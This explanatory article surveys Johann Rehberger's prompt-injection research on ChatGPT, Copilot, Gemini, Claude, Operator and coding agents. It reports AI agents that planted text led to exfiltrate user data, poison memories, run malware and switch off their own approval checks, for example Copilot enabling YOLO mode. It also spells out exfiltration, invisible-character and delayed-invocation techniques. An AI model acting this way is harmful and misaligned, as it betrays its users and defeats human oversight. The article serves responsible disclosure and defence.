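# Embrace The Red: Johann Rehberger's blog on prompt injection

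## What is Embrace The Red, and what is prompt injection?

Embrace The Red is the blog of the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who also writes as wunderwuzzi. Its first post, from December 2018, is about stolen login cookies. Since 2023 the blog has dealt mostly with prompt injection, an attack in which text given to an AI model makes it do something other than what the application's developer or user intended. These models are large language models (LLMs), which produce text from the text they receive and form the core of products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Rehberger attacks such products, reports the flaws to the vendors and publishes the results. He published most intensively in August 2025, in a series he titled the Month of AI Bugs.

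### From login cookies to AI

Rehberger's profession is red teaming. *What is red teaming?*, an IBM explainer by Anderson, Holdsworth and Kosinski, defines it as a simulated, nondestructive cyberattack that ethical hackers carry out to help an organisation find its weak points. Security people disagree about what separates red teaming from ordinary penetration testing. Rehberger mostly stays out of that argument. In *What does an offensive security team actually do?*, an October 2020 post on Embrace The Red, he suggests defining an offensive security team by the services it provides to the rest of the company.

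At Microsoft he set up a red team within Azure Data, part of the company's cloud business, and led it as Principal Security Engineering Manager. He then built another at Uber. By the 2025 congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, he was Red Team Director at the video game company Electronic Arts, according to the club's *Speaker Profile*. He has also taught ethical hacking at the University of Washington. Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) links the company's red team to a strategy called Assume Breach, in which defenders plan as if an intruder has already got in. Rehberger takes a similar approach in his posts, first to cookies and later to AI models.

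*Pass the Cookie and Pivot to the Clouds*, the opening post on Embrace The Red, starts with an intruder who already controls someone's computer. When a person logs in to a web service, the service checks the password and perhaps a code from a phone, then gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that shows the login was completed. An intruder who copies the cookie can open the account from another machine, and the service does not require the phone code again because it issued the cookie after those checks. Login cookies are designed to work this way, so there was no single bug for a vendor to patch. Rehberger recommended deleting cookies regularly, visiting sensitive sites from a separate machine, and having services require new proof of identity before risky operations.

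The technique soon entered ATT&CK, the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020) credits Rehberger as a contributor and describes how the hacking group APT29 used stolen cookies to reach cloud resources in the SolarWinds compromise. Other early entries in wunderwuzzi's index include KoiPhish, a phishing tool (January 2019), and *Beware of the Shadowbunny* (September 2020), on intruders who use virtual machines to stay hidden.

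Between those two posts, Rehberger published *Cybersecurity Attacks: Red Team Strategies* (2020), a 524-page guide to building an internal team of attackers. According to Packt's summary, companies need such a team because prevention alone is not enough, and they must also detect intruders and respond to them. In his announcement of the book on Embrace The Red, Rehberger stresses what he calls the homefield advantage, meaning that a company's own testers know its systems in a way that an outsider does not and should exploit that knowledge. The first half of the book, on running and measuring such a programme, is titled "Embracing The Red".

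### Husky AI

In September 2020 Rehberger turned to machine learning and began by building Husky AI, a small web service that estimates whether an uploaded picture shows a husky. In Embrace The Red's *The machine learning pipeline and attacks*, he calls it a playground for learning the subject and practising attacks.

In Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, Rehberger started by listing six assets worth protecting: the stored model, the training images, the public web interface, the notebook file that holds the development code, a key for Bing's image search and the login keys for the servers. A Microsoft tool generated a list of 96 possible threats to this hobby project, many of them repetitive.

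In the first attack of Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, the model classified a blank white picture as a husky, along with many pictures of random noise. After Rehberger retrained it with such images labelled as non-huskies, the highest score among about 100,000 random pictures was around 30%, well below the 50% needed to count as a husky.

Altering an existing picture took more work. In the *Machine Learning Attack Series*, Rehberger started with a photograph of a plush rabbit, which the model gave a 0.04% chance of being a husky. He added dots at random and kept those that raised the score, and after 451 queries the model classified the rabbit as a husky. The limit he had placed on the rate of queries would have slowed this attack to a few hours but not prevented it. With a copy of the model, he could calculate how to adjust each pixel, which worked much better. Forty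 rounds of adjustment raised the score to nearly 90% with only slight changes to the picture.

A copy of the model was therefore worth stealing, and the October post in the *Machine Learning Attack Series* describes a way to steal one that involves little machine learning. The attacker takes over an engineer's laptop, where a helper program keeps the engineer's login keys unlocked to avoid repeated passphrase prompts. The attacker can then use those keys to log in to the production server that stores the model file. Rehberger's remedy was to grant access temporarily and case by case. He also tried a method researchers had described, crafting images to fool a similar model in the hope that they would fool the original too. His images fooled several public image models but not Husky AI.

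An intruder who can write to the server can replace the model. In the *Machine Learning Attack Series*, Rehberger added a backdoor by training the model a little further so that it would classify any picture with a large purple dot in the lower right corner as a husky. The backdoor worked, but accuracy on 1,316 test images fell from the mid-80s to 71%, a drop that routine testing would catch. He then had the web server compare the model file with a stored fingerprint before loading it, so an intruder has to tamper with two things instead of one. He also proposed access logs and regular tests of the model's predictions.

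Husky AI was a learner's project, so the ease of fooling it is weak evidence about commercial image classifiers. The weaknesses in the system around the model are more relevant elsewhere. The theft depended on a login key and the backdoor on permission to overwrite a file, and neither had anything to do with how a neural network recognises dogs. In the November 2020 overview *Machine Learning Attack Series*, wunderwuzzi23 also concluded that weak access control and exposed credentials endanger AI systems as well as other systems.

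### Why a model can take data for instructions

Attacks on Husky AI required altered pixels or a stolen key, but a single sentence can be enough to attack an application built on an LLM, because of how such applications assemble their input.

The developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the user types a request. If the request concerns a web page, the application fetches the page. It then combines all of this with the earlier conversation into a single text, and the model predicts what should come next, one fragment of a word at a time. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the application sends the whole text again at every turn. Instructions and data therefore reach the model in the same text. A developer can put quotation marks or other dividers around the untrusted part, but those dividers are only more text for the model to process. In his conference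 slides *Prompt Injections in the Wild*, Rehberger (2023) states that such dividers do not work as a defence.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about gardening, and the page's author has added a line asking for a joke at the end. A human reader would find the line odd, but the model may treat it as part of the task and end the summary with a joke.

Rehberger demonstrated this on ChatGPT in May 2023. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* reports that he added instructions to the transcript of one of his own videos and asked ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT told a joke and called itself a genie. It could fetch the transcript through plugins, add-ons that connected it to outside services. Embrace The Red's *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* describes the attack as another sign that hastily built integrations were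 spreading the problem. OpenAI later withdrew plugins, which closed that route but did not fix the underlying weakness.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older web flaw in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a poorly written program runs them. SQL injection has a dependable fix, since the program can send the command and the data to the database separately. Rehberger made the comparison in early 2023, in Embrace The Red's *AI Injections*, but he recognized that keeping instructions apart from data is very difficult in an LLM. He thought the attack was closer to social engineering, which means talking a person into something.

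The same post distinguishes two forms of the attack. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types something meant to override the developer's instructions. Indirect prompt injection works through content that the model reads during a task, such as a web page, email or file. The user is then usually the victim, and may only have asked for a summary. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce what its maker has forbidden. But Rehberger pointed out that most jailbreaks work on the model itself, even without a developer's prompt to override.

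To demonstrate the indirect form, he hid a harmless instruction in the post in text one pixel high. It told any AI that analysed the page to answer only in emoji. He included a screenshot of the result and invited readers to try their own assistants on the page. This way of hiding instructions has remained effective. In August 2025, Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* drew attention to an attack in which the researcher Michael Bargury put instructions for ChatGPT into a shared document in white, size-one type.

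Rehberger's history of prompt injection begins with the company Preamble, which reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022. Riley Goodside brought it to wider notice that September, and Simon Willison named it. Kai Greshake and colleagues then described the indirect form in an early 2023 paper, *Not what you've signed up for*, and Rehberger thanks them in his post for pioneering work. His own contribution has been to test one commercial product after another for the flaw.

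### What comes out of the model

On 15 April 2023, Rehberger turned from the model's input to its output in the Embrace The Red post *Don't blindly trust LLM responses. Threats to chatbots*, which advises developers to treat every response as untrusted data. If a stranger's text can steer a model, the stranger may also control what the model writes. A program that pastes the response into a web page may run an attacker's script, and one that passes it to a command line may run an attacker's commands.

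Rehberger had noticed a less obvious danger while building a chatbot for the messaging service Discord. Many chat applications automatically fetch any link that appears in a conversation to show a preview of the page. If injected text leads the bot to write a link whose address contains a summary of the conversation, the preview request sends that summary to whoever owns the address, without anyone clicking the link. Moving private data to a place that an attacker can read is called data exfiltration. Rehberger logged automatic requests from six applications, including Slack, Microsoft Teams and Telegram. Previews are an intended feature of these applications, so the people who build bots had to address the problem. He later added guidance on previews in Slack.

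His general advice was to give a bot no more permissions than it needs and to have a person review anything risky. He had followed the second rule in Yolo, his own command-line assistant, which by default shows the user each command and waits for approval. He thought a second model supervising the first might help, but that it would suffer from the same problem.

### Trust No AI

By the end of 2024 the blog held dozens of findings. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) sorted them by the harm they cause, using the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability that security teams already apply to other software.

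Confidentiality means that private information stays private. A flaw in Amazon Q for Business, an assistant for company staff, put confidentiality at risk. The assistant displayed clickable links, and injected text could use a link's address to send data out. Amazon had fixed the flaw by the time of the paper by no longer rendering links.

Integrity means that nobody can improperly alter information. Google added AI writing features to Google Docs in 2023. Rehberger found that instructions hidden in a document could turn a requested summary into a scam message urging the reader to call a phone number. He reported this on 22 June 2023, and it was still unresolved in December 2024. He observed that the vendors' common response to such problems was a notice that AI makes mistakes.

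Availability means that a system works when someone needs it. Rehberger tried to trap ChatGPT in a loop by having a tool (a function that the model can call, such as web search) return an instruction to call the same tool again. OpenAI had foreseen this and stopped the loop after ten calls. A simpler method worked on Microsoft's Copilot, where an instruction planted in an email made the assistant refuse to summarise that email.

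The paper collects Rehberger's own demonstrations, which show that the attacks work on real products but not how often criminals use them. He acknowledges that the three categories overlap. A misleading link, for example, damages integrity when it appears and confidentiality when someone clicks it. The scheme gives a security team a familiar way to judge how serious an injection is, by asking what it would let an attacker read, change or stop, but it does not provide a way to prevent one. Rehberger writes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, has no precise rules for preventing it, so he asks vendors to document what security their applications can guarantee. Half of the paper's sixteen scenarios concern confidentiality, and one of those, a leak through images in a chatbot's reply, had affected at least eleven products.

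## How could planted text make a chatbot leak its user's data?

### Images that carry text

Images can leak a conversation in the same way as the link previews Rehberger had noticed in chat applications. Chatbots write replies in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, which the chat window converts into a web page. If a reply contains an image, the browser fetches it without waiting for a click, even if the image is a single transparent pixel. An attacker can therefore plant text that gets the model to put private data in the address of an image on the attacker's server, and the browser sends the data there when it requests the image.

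This became public in April 2023, when the software engineer Roman Samoilenko described, in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, a website that secretly adds instructions to any text a visitor copies from it. A visitor who pastes the text into ChatGPT pastes the instructions too. In Samoilenko's tests, ChatGPT then attached the invisible image to later answers in the same chat. Results varied from one run to the next, and ChatGPT passed on earlier prompts and code far more readily than passwords. Willison (2023) drew attention to the method on 14 April in a note with the same title and called it ingenious.

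Rehberger had reported the same weakness to Microsoft on 8 April. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* he demonstrates that instructions planted in a comment or an advertisement on that page could make it leak other text from the page. The leak began after two turns of conversation. Microsoft responded with a Content Security Policy, a website's list of the servers from which the browser may load material. Bing Chat's list allowed images from four Bing addresses. Rehberger's original timeline dates the fix to 15 June 2023, when Microsoft notified him, though he later gave the month as May.

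Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini, already had such a policy when Rehberger tested it in September 2023. Google had just connected Bard to its users' Gmail and Drive, so a stranger could plant instructions by sharing a document with someone. Rehberger, working with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake, found a way past the policy, which he explains in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*. The policy allowed images from Google's domains, and Google lets its customers run small programs on some of them, so a program that Rehberger controlled could receive the image request and record the chat. He reported the flaw on 19 September, and Google confirmed a fix on 19 October. The policy had not changed and images still appeared, so he inferred that Google now filtered data out of the image addresses.

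### Three years of repairs at OpenAI

OpenAI took much longer. Rehberger reported the leak on 9 April 2023, and OpenAI triaged it as "won't fix", he recounts in the Embrace The Red post *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. By September he had found a way to extract whole conversations. Some ChatGPT plugins could turn a chat into a document, a diagram or a video with the text in its subtitles, so the image request only had to carry a link to the result.

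He also built a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user can configure and share) to steal what people typed into it. In December 2023 he demonstrated it live on a consenting volunteer, whose conversation appeared on Rehberger's server. The next day ChatGPT's web version began checking images before it loaded them.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes the check, called url_safe. Before showing an image, the web page sends the image's address to an OpenAI server, which checks whether it is safe. OpenAI did not publish the criteria, so Rehberger probed them with 36 addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit. ChatGPT loaded nine of them, so text could still leak one character at a time, though slowly and in a pattern that OpenAI could spot in its logs. Because the web page started the check, each of ChatGPT's other apps needed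 its own copy of the fix. The iPhone app did not have it, and OpenAI released the Android and macOS apps without it too.

OpenAI also repeated Google's mistake with Bard. The check accepted addresses on a Microsoft cloud storage domain where any customer can open an account and read the access logs. Rehberger reported this in October 2024, and OpenAI had not fixed it when he published *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* in 2025. By then ChatGPT could draw on a user's past conversations, so those could leak too. OpenAI stopped these attacks with further checks around August 2025.

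A chatbot can leak data even if it is blocked from opening any address it composes itself. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) showed this with ChatGPT's browsing tool, which would open an address only if it appeared word for word in the prompt. Schwartzman supplied one address for each age bracket and had ChatGPT open the one that matched the user. The choice of address revealed the user's approximate age, although none of the addresses contained private information. OpenAI deemed the report not applicable.

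In January 2026 OpenAI published the rule it had settled on in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. A crawler with no access to conversations records the addresses it finds on the public web, and ChatGPT automatically loads only an address that exactly matches one of these. For any other address, the application tells the model to try a different site or warns the user. A recorded address is unlikely to contain the user's secrets because it existed independently of the conversation. OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites partly because a trusted site may redirect the browser to an untrusted one, and partly because frequent warnings train people to click through them.

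In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger welcomed the change but pointed out that his 2023 trick still applied. An attacker with a large website probably has 36 pages that the crawler has already seen, and can assign a letter or digit to each. A request to one of N addresses carries at most log₂(N) bits, or about 5.2 bits for 36 pages. That is very little for a long document, which would take one request per character. But a six-digit login code holds just under 20 bits, so four requests could carry it in principle, or six at one digit each. With thousands of known addresses, each request could carry more. Rehberger suggested preventing repeat visits to the same address within a session, which would make this harder.

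The security company Radware also used the same route to leak data one letter at a time, in an attack it called ZombieAgent, according to the January 2026 news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from opening links found in emails unless they appeared in a public index or came from the user.

The new rule did not immediately stop every leak of the older kind. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) reports that on 3 February 2026, six days after OpenAI's announcement, ChatGPT put a fictitious user's birthday into a web address and sent it to the researchers' server. This was a proof of concept with no success rate given, but the rule is meant to block exactly this kind of address. One possible explanation, from Rehberger's post, is that some of OpenAI's developers do not know about the safeguard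 or do not apply it in their part of the product. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported Permiso Security's finding that ChatGPT still automatically loaded images from pages it had summarised, which could help with phishing. OpenAI has also introduced a Lockdown Mode that restricts outgoing requests more broadly (Willison, 2026).

### Plugins that act for the user

An image request can leak only what is already in the conversation, but plugins let an attacker fetch more. Rehberger first noticed this when text on a website caused ChatGPT to search for flights through the Expedia plugin, although the user hadn't asked it to. He named the problem Cross Plugin Request Forgery, meaning that content fetched by one plugin causes another to act without the user's request.

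The flight search was harmless, so he looked for a plugin with access to something private. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* (2023) combined WebPilot, which reads web pages, with Zapier, which connects ChatGPT to services such as email. A user asked ChatGPT to open a page containing planted instructions. Following those instructions, ChatGPT used Zapier to retrieve the user's latest email, summarised it and added the summary to a web address. It then used WebPilot to open that address, which sent the summary to the attacker.

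Security researchers call a program in ChatGPT's position a confused deputy, because someone tricks it into using legitimate authority that they lack themselves. Here, that authority was the user's permission to read email. Zapier received a properly authorised request and could not detect that a stranger's web page had prompted it. Zapier promptly fixed its side by requiring the user to confirm the action while logged in. A confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because planted text could have made ChatGPT open the link itself.

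Rehberger then counted other plugins that might be exposed. He reports in Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* that 51 of 445 approved plugins used OAuth, which lets a plugin act in a user's account without knowing the password. This gave the plugins valuable access but didn't prove they were vulnerable. He sampled only a few and found several that were. One of them, Chat with Code, could make a user's private code repositories public after ChatGPT read a malicious page.

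OpenAI had by then said in its rules that it would reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation, but Rehberger's results suggested that its reviewers were not enforcing this. He wanted OpenAI to require confirmation within ChatGPT itself, so that safety would not depend on each developer. OpenAI removed Chat with Code, but Rehberger notes that the actions custom GPTs can call, which succeeded plugins, have the same underlying problem. A developer can mark an action as consequential so that ChatGPT asks the user first, but that decision is still up to the developer.

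### Text that people cannot see

Confirmation helps only if people can see what they are approving. In January 2024, Riley Goodside showed that pasted text could contain instructions invisible to the person pasting it. ChatGPT followed them and created an image. Rehberger calls this technique ASCII smuggling and explains it in *ASCII Smuggler Tool*.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a block called Tags that contains a copy of ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Most software doesn't display the characters in this block, but many models can read them, probably because some occurred in their training data. The models can also write them, so a reply may contain text that its reader cannot see. Rehberger built a tool that converts ordinary text to Tags characters and back, which lets testers reveal hidden messages. Applications can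 prevent hidden messages of this kind by removing Tags characters both before text reaches the model and before a reply reaches the user.

Rehberger reported the weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, on 17 January 2024. Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. He objected that the weakness could be serious when combined with others, and on 10 February he sent Microsoft a demonstration that stole sales figures.

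Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack that began with an email or shared document containing planted instructions. When the user asked Copilot about it, the instructions made Copilot search the user's other emails and documents, which it did without asking for approval. Copilot then wrote the contents of a message in invisible characters at the end of a harmless-looking link. If the user clicked the link, the attacker received the message. In March Rehberger showed that the same method could steal login codes for Slack.

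The need for a click made this weaker than the image leak, which Microsoft had already closed. Copilot's automatic search partly offset that weakness by letting the attacker reach messages the user had never mentioned in the chat. Microsoft fixed the chain by July 2024, and Rehberger published it on 24 August. Copilot had stopped displaying links, but planted text could still influence its replies. Microsoft did not answer Rehberger's request for details of the fix.

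### Memories that outlast the chat

In the attacks described so far, starting a new chat removes the planted text. But ChatGPT's memory feature saves notes about the user and adds them to the model's input in later conversations, so a planted note reappears in each one.

In May 2024, Rehberger reported in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* that documents in a connected Google Drive, uploaded images and web pages could make ChatGPT save false memories or delete real ones. Web pages were the hardest to use for this, and he suspected OpenAI had quietly added some protection there. OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue", not a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed because a stranger could alter data stored in a user's account.

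A month later he sent OpenAI a demonstration that was harder to dismiss, an attack he named SpAIware. The macOS app lacked the url_safe check, so he planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory to load an image with every reply and put the user's messages in the image's address. From then on, the app sent the attacker everything the user typed and every answer, in new chats as well as the current one.

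OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024 with version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app. In *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, Rehberger stresses that the fix covered only the image requests. Untrusted content could still write memories, and he advises users to review theirs regularly.

As a safeguard, Google generally kept Gemini from calling sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while it processed untrusted content. Rehberger got around this by delaying the call, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025). A planted document made Gemini end its summary with a question and save false information to memory if the user answered with a common word such as "yes". Gemini then treated the call as if the user had requested it. In the demonstration, Gemini recorded that its user was 102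 years old and believed the earth was flat.

Rehberger reported this in December 2024, more than a year after he reported the delaying technique itself. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, and had not announced a fix when he published. That rating is partly defensible, because the user had to bring in the malicious document and keep talking, Gemini displayed a notice when it saved a memory, and the demonstration planted falsehoods but didn't send any data out. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual could still be serious, since a false memory may distort many later answers.

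Rehberger's later work on Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how much the harm from planted text depends on whether data can get out. In late 2025 he used a delayed instruction to plant a memory in Copilot and combined it with a new leak. Copilot could display small web pages inside the chat. Microsoft had blocked images in these pages, but they could still load fonts from outside servers, and a font's address can carry text just as an image's can. The memory made Copilot send out passwords that the user mentioned in later chats. Microsoft reported the memory flaws fixed in December 2025 and closed the font leak on 5 March 2026, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. The leak is listed as CVE-2026-24299 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

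### Replies that another program runs

Rehberger warned in 2023 that a program might run a model's reply as code. In late 2024 he found that DeepSeek's chat page did this, a classic web flaw called cross-site scripting. Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* explains how planted instructions in an uploaded file could make the model write code that read the user's login token from the browser. Anyone with the token could take over the account, as with the stolen cookies in his first blog post. DeepSeek fixed the flaw within about a day of his report. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* applies the idea to command-line programs, building on Leon Derczynski's discovery that models can write the invisible codes that control terminals. These codes can change what appears on the screen, copy text to the clipboard and in some cases leak data. No single vendor could fix this for every program, so Rehberger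 advised developers to convert control codes into visible characters before printing a model's reply.

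## What changed when AI systems could use a computer?

A chatbot that follows instructions planted by an attacker can leak what it has read, including anything it can fetch from connected services. An agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps, can also run programs, change files and use the accounts its user is logged in to. It works in a loop, checking the result of each action before choosing the next. In *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, Rehberger (2026) compares this to the decision loop of fighter pilots and warns that a prompt injection can turn the loop into a weapon. The attacker doesn't have to plan for all the obstacles, because a capable agent will look for ways around them.

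### A program from a web page

In October 2024 Anthropic released Claude Computer Use, a beta feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer by looking at screenshots, using a browser and running commands. Within days Rehberger tested whether a web page could make Claude install malware. He set up a server like those intruders use to control other people's machines, and put a program on the web that would connect any computer that ran it to the server.

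Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* recounts that Claude at first refused the page's instruction to fetch the program from the command line, saying the address was untrusted. When a page presented the program as a support tool, Claude downloaded it through the browser. It couldn't find the file, so it searched the computer for it, then changed its permissions and ran it. The machine then connected to Rehberger's server, and he could control it remotely. He named such hijacked systems ZombAIs.

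Anthropic had warned of this. TechRadar's *Claude AI and other systems could be vulnerable* quotes its advice to isolate Claude "from sensitive data and actions" because of prompt injection. According to Rehberger's slides *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), Anthropic closed his report as "Informative", saying the disclaimer already covered the risk. He concluded that customers had to protect themselves, and advised them to limit which network addresses such an agent can reach. Anthropic's position was reasonable for a beta feature, since no single programming error caused the problem. But the warning left users to isolate the agent themselves, and an agent without access to anything sensitive can do much less.

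Rehberger later tricked Claude with a version of ClickFix, an attack in which a web page persuades people to paste and run a harmful command themselves. State-linked hacking groups already use ClickFix against humans.

### Operator's confirmation prompts

OpenAI put more safeguards into Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on OpenAI's servers. It launched Operator as a research preview in January 2025. In a launch statement that Willison reproduced, OpenAI reported that the model had recognised all but one of the prompt injections in an early internal test. A second model monitored for suspicious content and could pause the work. OpenAI also told Operator to ignore any instructions on the screen, according to the system prompt that Rehberger obtained that January.

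Rehberger paid $200 for a month's access to Operator. His February 2025 post *ChatGPT Operator* describes three kinds of interruption. On some sites, Operator prompted the user to watch what it was doing. It sometimes requested confirmation in the chat before taking an action. When a task moved from one website to another, a separate dialogue could stop the task until the user agreed to continue, often with only a generic warning that some website might contain conflicting instructions.

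These checks mostly appeared when Operator was about to submit a form, and hardly ever when it was only typing. But a web page can send text to its owner as someone types it, before anyone presses a button. Rehberger built such a page and planted instructions in an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Issues are public problem reports, and strangers can post them on most projects. When asked to look at the issue, Operator opened the settings of a test account on the forum Hacker News, copied its private email address and typed it into Rehberger's page. A similar test on Booking.com leaked an address and a phone number.

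Other attempts failed. When the planted text told Operator to press an "Update" button, it usually stopped to ask. It once changed a GitHub status message without asking, but Rehberger could not reproduce that. He stresses that attacks and defences are both probabilistic, so an attack that fails once may work on another try. He had sent OpenAI his demonstrations about three weeks before publishing, and this route no longer worked by the time he published. OpenAI did not explain the fix.

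The safeguards tended to trigger just before a risky action, after the planted text had taken control. Rehberger took this as a sign that OpenAI was trying to catch harmful actions because it could not prevent the injection itself. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted a similar statement from OpenAI, which said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the agent mode in its Atlas browser "expands the security threat surface".

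### The Month of AI Bugs

By then, programmers were giving coding agents more access than Operator had. These agents read a project's files, edit them and run commands, often on a computer that also holds passwords and login keys. In August 2025 Rehberger published 29 posts about such tools as the Month of AI Bugs. The project's website, Embrace The Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), gives its aims as making the risks better known and drawing attention to vendors that had not responded to reports.

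The list in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* covers agents that run on the programmer's machine, such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Amp, Cline, Amazon Q Developer and Amazon's Kiro. It also covers agents that run in the cloud, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules, Devin and Manus. Four of the posts are about Windsurf.

Many of the flaws had already appeared in chatbots. Several agents leaked data through images, and Windsurf could store planted instructions in its memory, as ChatGPT had with SpAIware. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarised the first fifteen posts and the flaws they had in common. Some agents could send data out through any tool that made a web request, others ran whatever commands the planted text contained, and a few could edit their own settings to gain more powers.

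Lists of approved websites also failed, for the same reason they had at Google and OpenAI. The list Codex suggested for common programming needs included a Microsoft cloud domain where anyone can rent a server. A file-access tool from Anthropic had a more conventional bug. It checked only whether a file's location began with the permitted folder's name, so files in another folder whose name began the same way could pass.

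The table gives outcomes that Rehberger reported for six of the products during 2025.

| Product | What planted text could make it do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Send out secrets through commands that needed no approval | Fixed 6 June 2025 |
| Amazon Q Developer | Start other programs through an approved file-search command | Fixed 17 July 2025 |
| Amp | Change its own settings to allow new commands | Fixed before 5 August 2025 |
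| GitHub Copilot | Switch off approval for its later actions | Fixed 12 August 2025 |
| Kiro | Change its own settings to allow all commands | Fixed before the end of August 2025 |
| Google Jules | Follow instructions in invisible characters | Underlying Gemini models still affected in December 2025 |

Amazon and Anthropic each fixed their flaws listed here in less than two weeks. Willison found an "alarming number" of other cases where the vendor had not fixed the problem after 90 or 120 days. His explanation was that most of these fixes would have made the tool much less useful. Programmers want an agent that can browse freely and run any command, but those same abilities make it dangerous.

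### The AI Kill Chain

Rehberger presented the research at six conferences and reused its title for a paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), published in February 2026. The paper counts over two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities and describes the pattern behind them as the AI Kill Chain. In security, a kill chain is a breakdown of an attack into the stages it has to pass through. This one has three:

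1. **Prompt injection.** The agent reads text that an attacker has planted, for example in a web page or a bug report.
2. **Confused deputy.** The agent uses its legitimate authority for the attacker, as ChatGPT did when a web page made it read a user's email.
3. **Automatic tool invocation.** The agent calls a tool without asking anyone, and the harm is done.

Rehberger planted text on a web page that Devin visited. Devin treated the text as part of its job and, without asking for approval, called a tool that makes part of its machine reachable from the internet. The tool exists so that programmers can preview their work, but here it exposed Devin's files to an outsider.

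Willison's "lethal trifecta" inspired the AI Kill Chain. The trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out explains leaks well, but the AI Kill Chain also covers harm that involves no leak, such as deleting files or installing a program. Its middle stage is more a description of what has gone wrong than an event, so the chain works better as a list of conditions than as a timeline. It still helps developers decide where to intervene. Nobody can reliably stop a model from following planted text, but ordinary software can block a tool from running until a person approves.

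Rehberger says he usually began looking for such chains by getting the agent to reveal its system prompt, which lists its tools. He then checked which tools could do the most harm, which of them ran without the user's consent, and whether planted text could trigger them. If he found a promising combination, he built a demonstration and reported it.

This method can show that an attack is possible, and a vendor can reproduce the result. It doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds, and a product with more posts about it is not necessarily less safe than one with fewer. Rehberger also tended to put the planted text in a source code file because that was easiest to test, so the demonstrations show little about how hard it would be to get such text to a real programmer's agent.

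Other researchers have tested coding assistants more systematically. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes AIShellJack, a program that gives an assistant a normal task in a project containing a malicious file of coding rules, then records the commands the assistant runs. The researchers used it on mid-2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot with five real codebases in four programming languages. The attacks worked across languages, tools and underlying models, so the researchers called the problem a "fundamental architectural flaw". This supports Rehberger's view that the problem extends beyond a few careless vendors.

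### How Copilot could switch off its own safeguards

GitHub Copilot is the clearest case from that August. Its agent mode works inside Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and normally needs the programmer's approval before it runs a command. Rehberger noticed that it saved edits to project files on disk immediately, without the approval step that many other editors include when they show a proposed change.

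Copilot could write to the file that held the editor's settings for that project. The standard version of the editor included an experimental setting that turned off every confirmation, which programmers call YOLO mode, for "you only live once". Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that planted text could make Copilot turn this setting on, after which it would run commands without asking. This is remote code execution, a flaw that lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer.

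The approval prompt worked as designed, but the setting that controlled it was mistakenly kept where the agent could change it. Rehberger demonstrated the attack by opening the calculator on Windows and macOS, a standard harmless proof, and then by taking remote control of the machine. He also tried the attack with invisible characters, which worked several times but was unreliable because models often refused and the editor usually displayed a warning about the characters.

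He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, told him some weeks later that it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix on 12 August with its monthly security updates. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzuk had also found it. When Microsoft asked for more information, Rehberger looked further and found other project files that Copilot could edit with similar results. He recommended that a person approve any change before the agent saves it.

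The flaw's catalogue number is CVE-2025-53773. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives it a severity of 7.8 out of 10, or "High". An attacker can take over the victim's machine completely without having an account on it, but only after someone uses Copilot on the planted text. The entry lists Visual Studio 2022, a separate Microsoft product, as affected in versions before 17.14.12, which contains the fix. On 13 August, the day after the fix came out, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

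The fix may not have held. In a November 2025 post on Intruder, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, a researcher using the name Ari_MaccariTA reported bypassing it and named a newer Microsoft fix, CVE-2025-64660.

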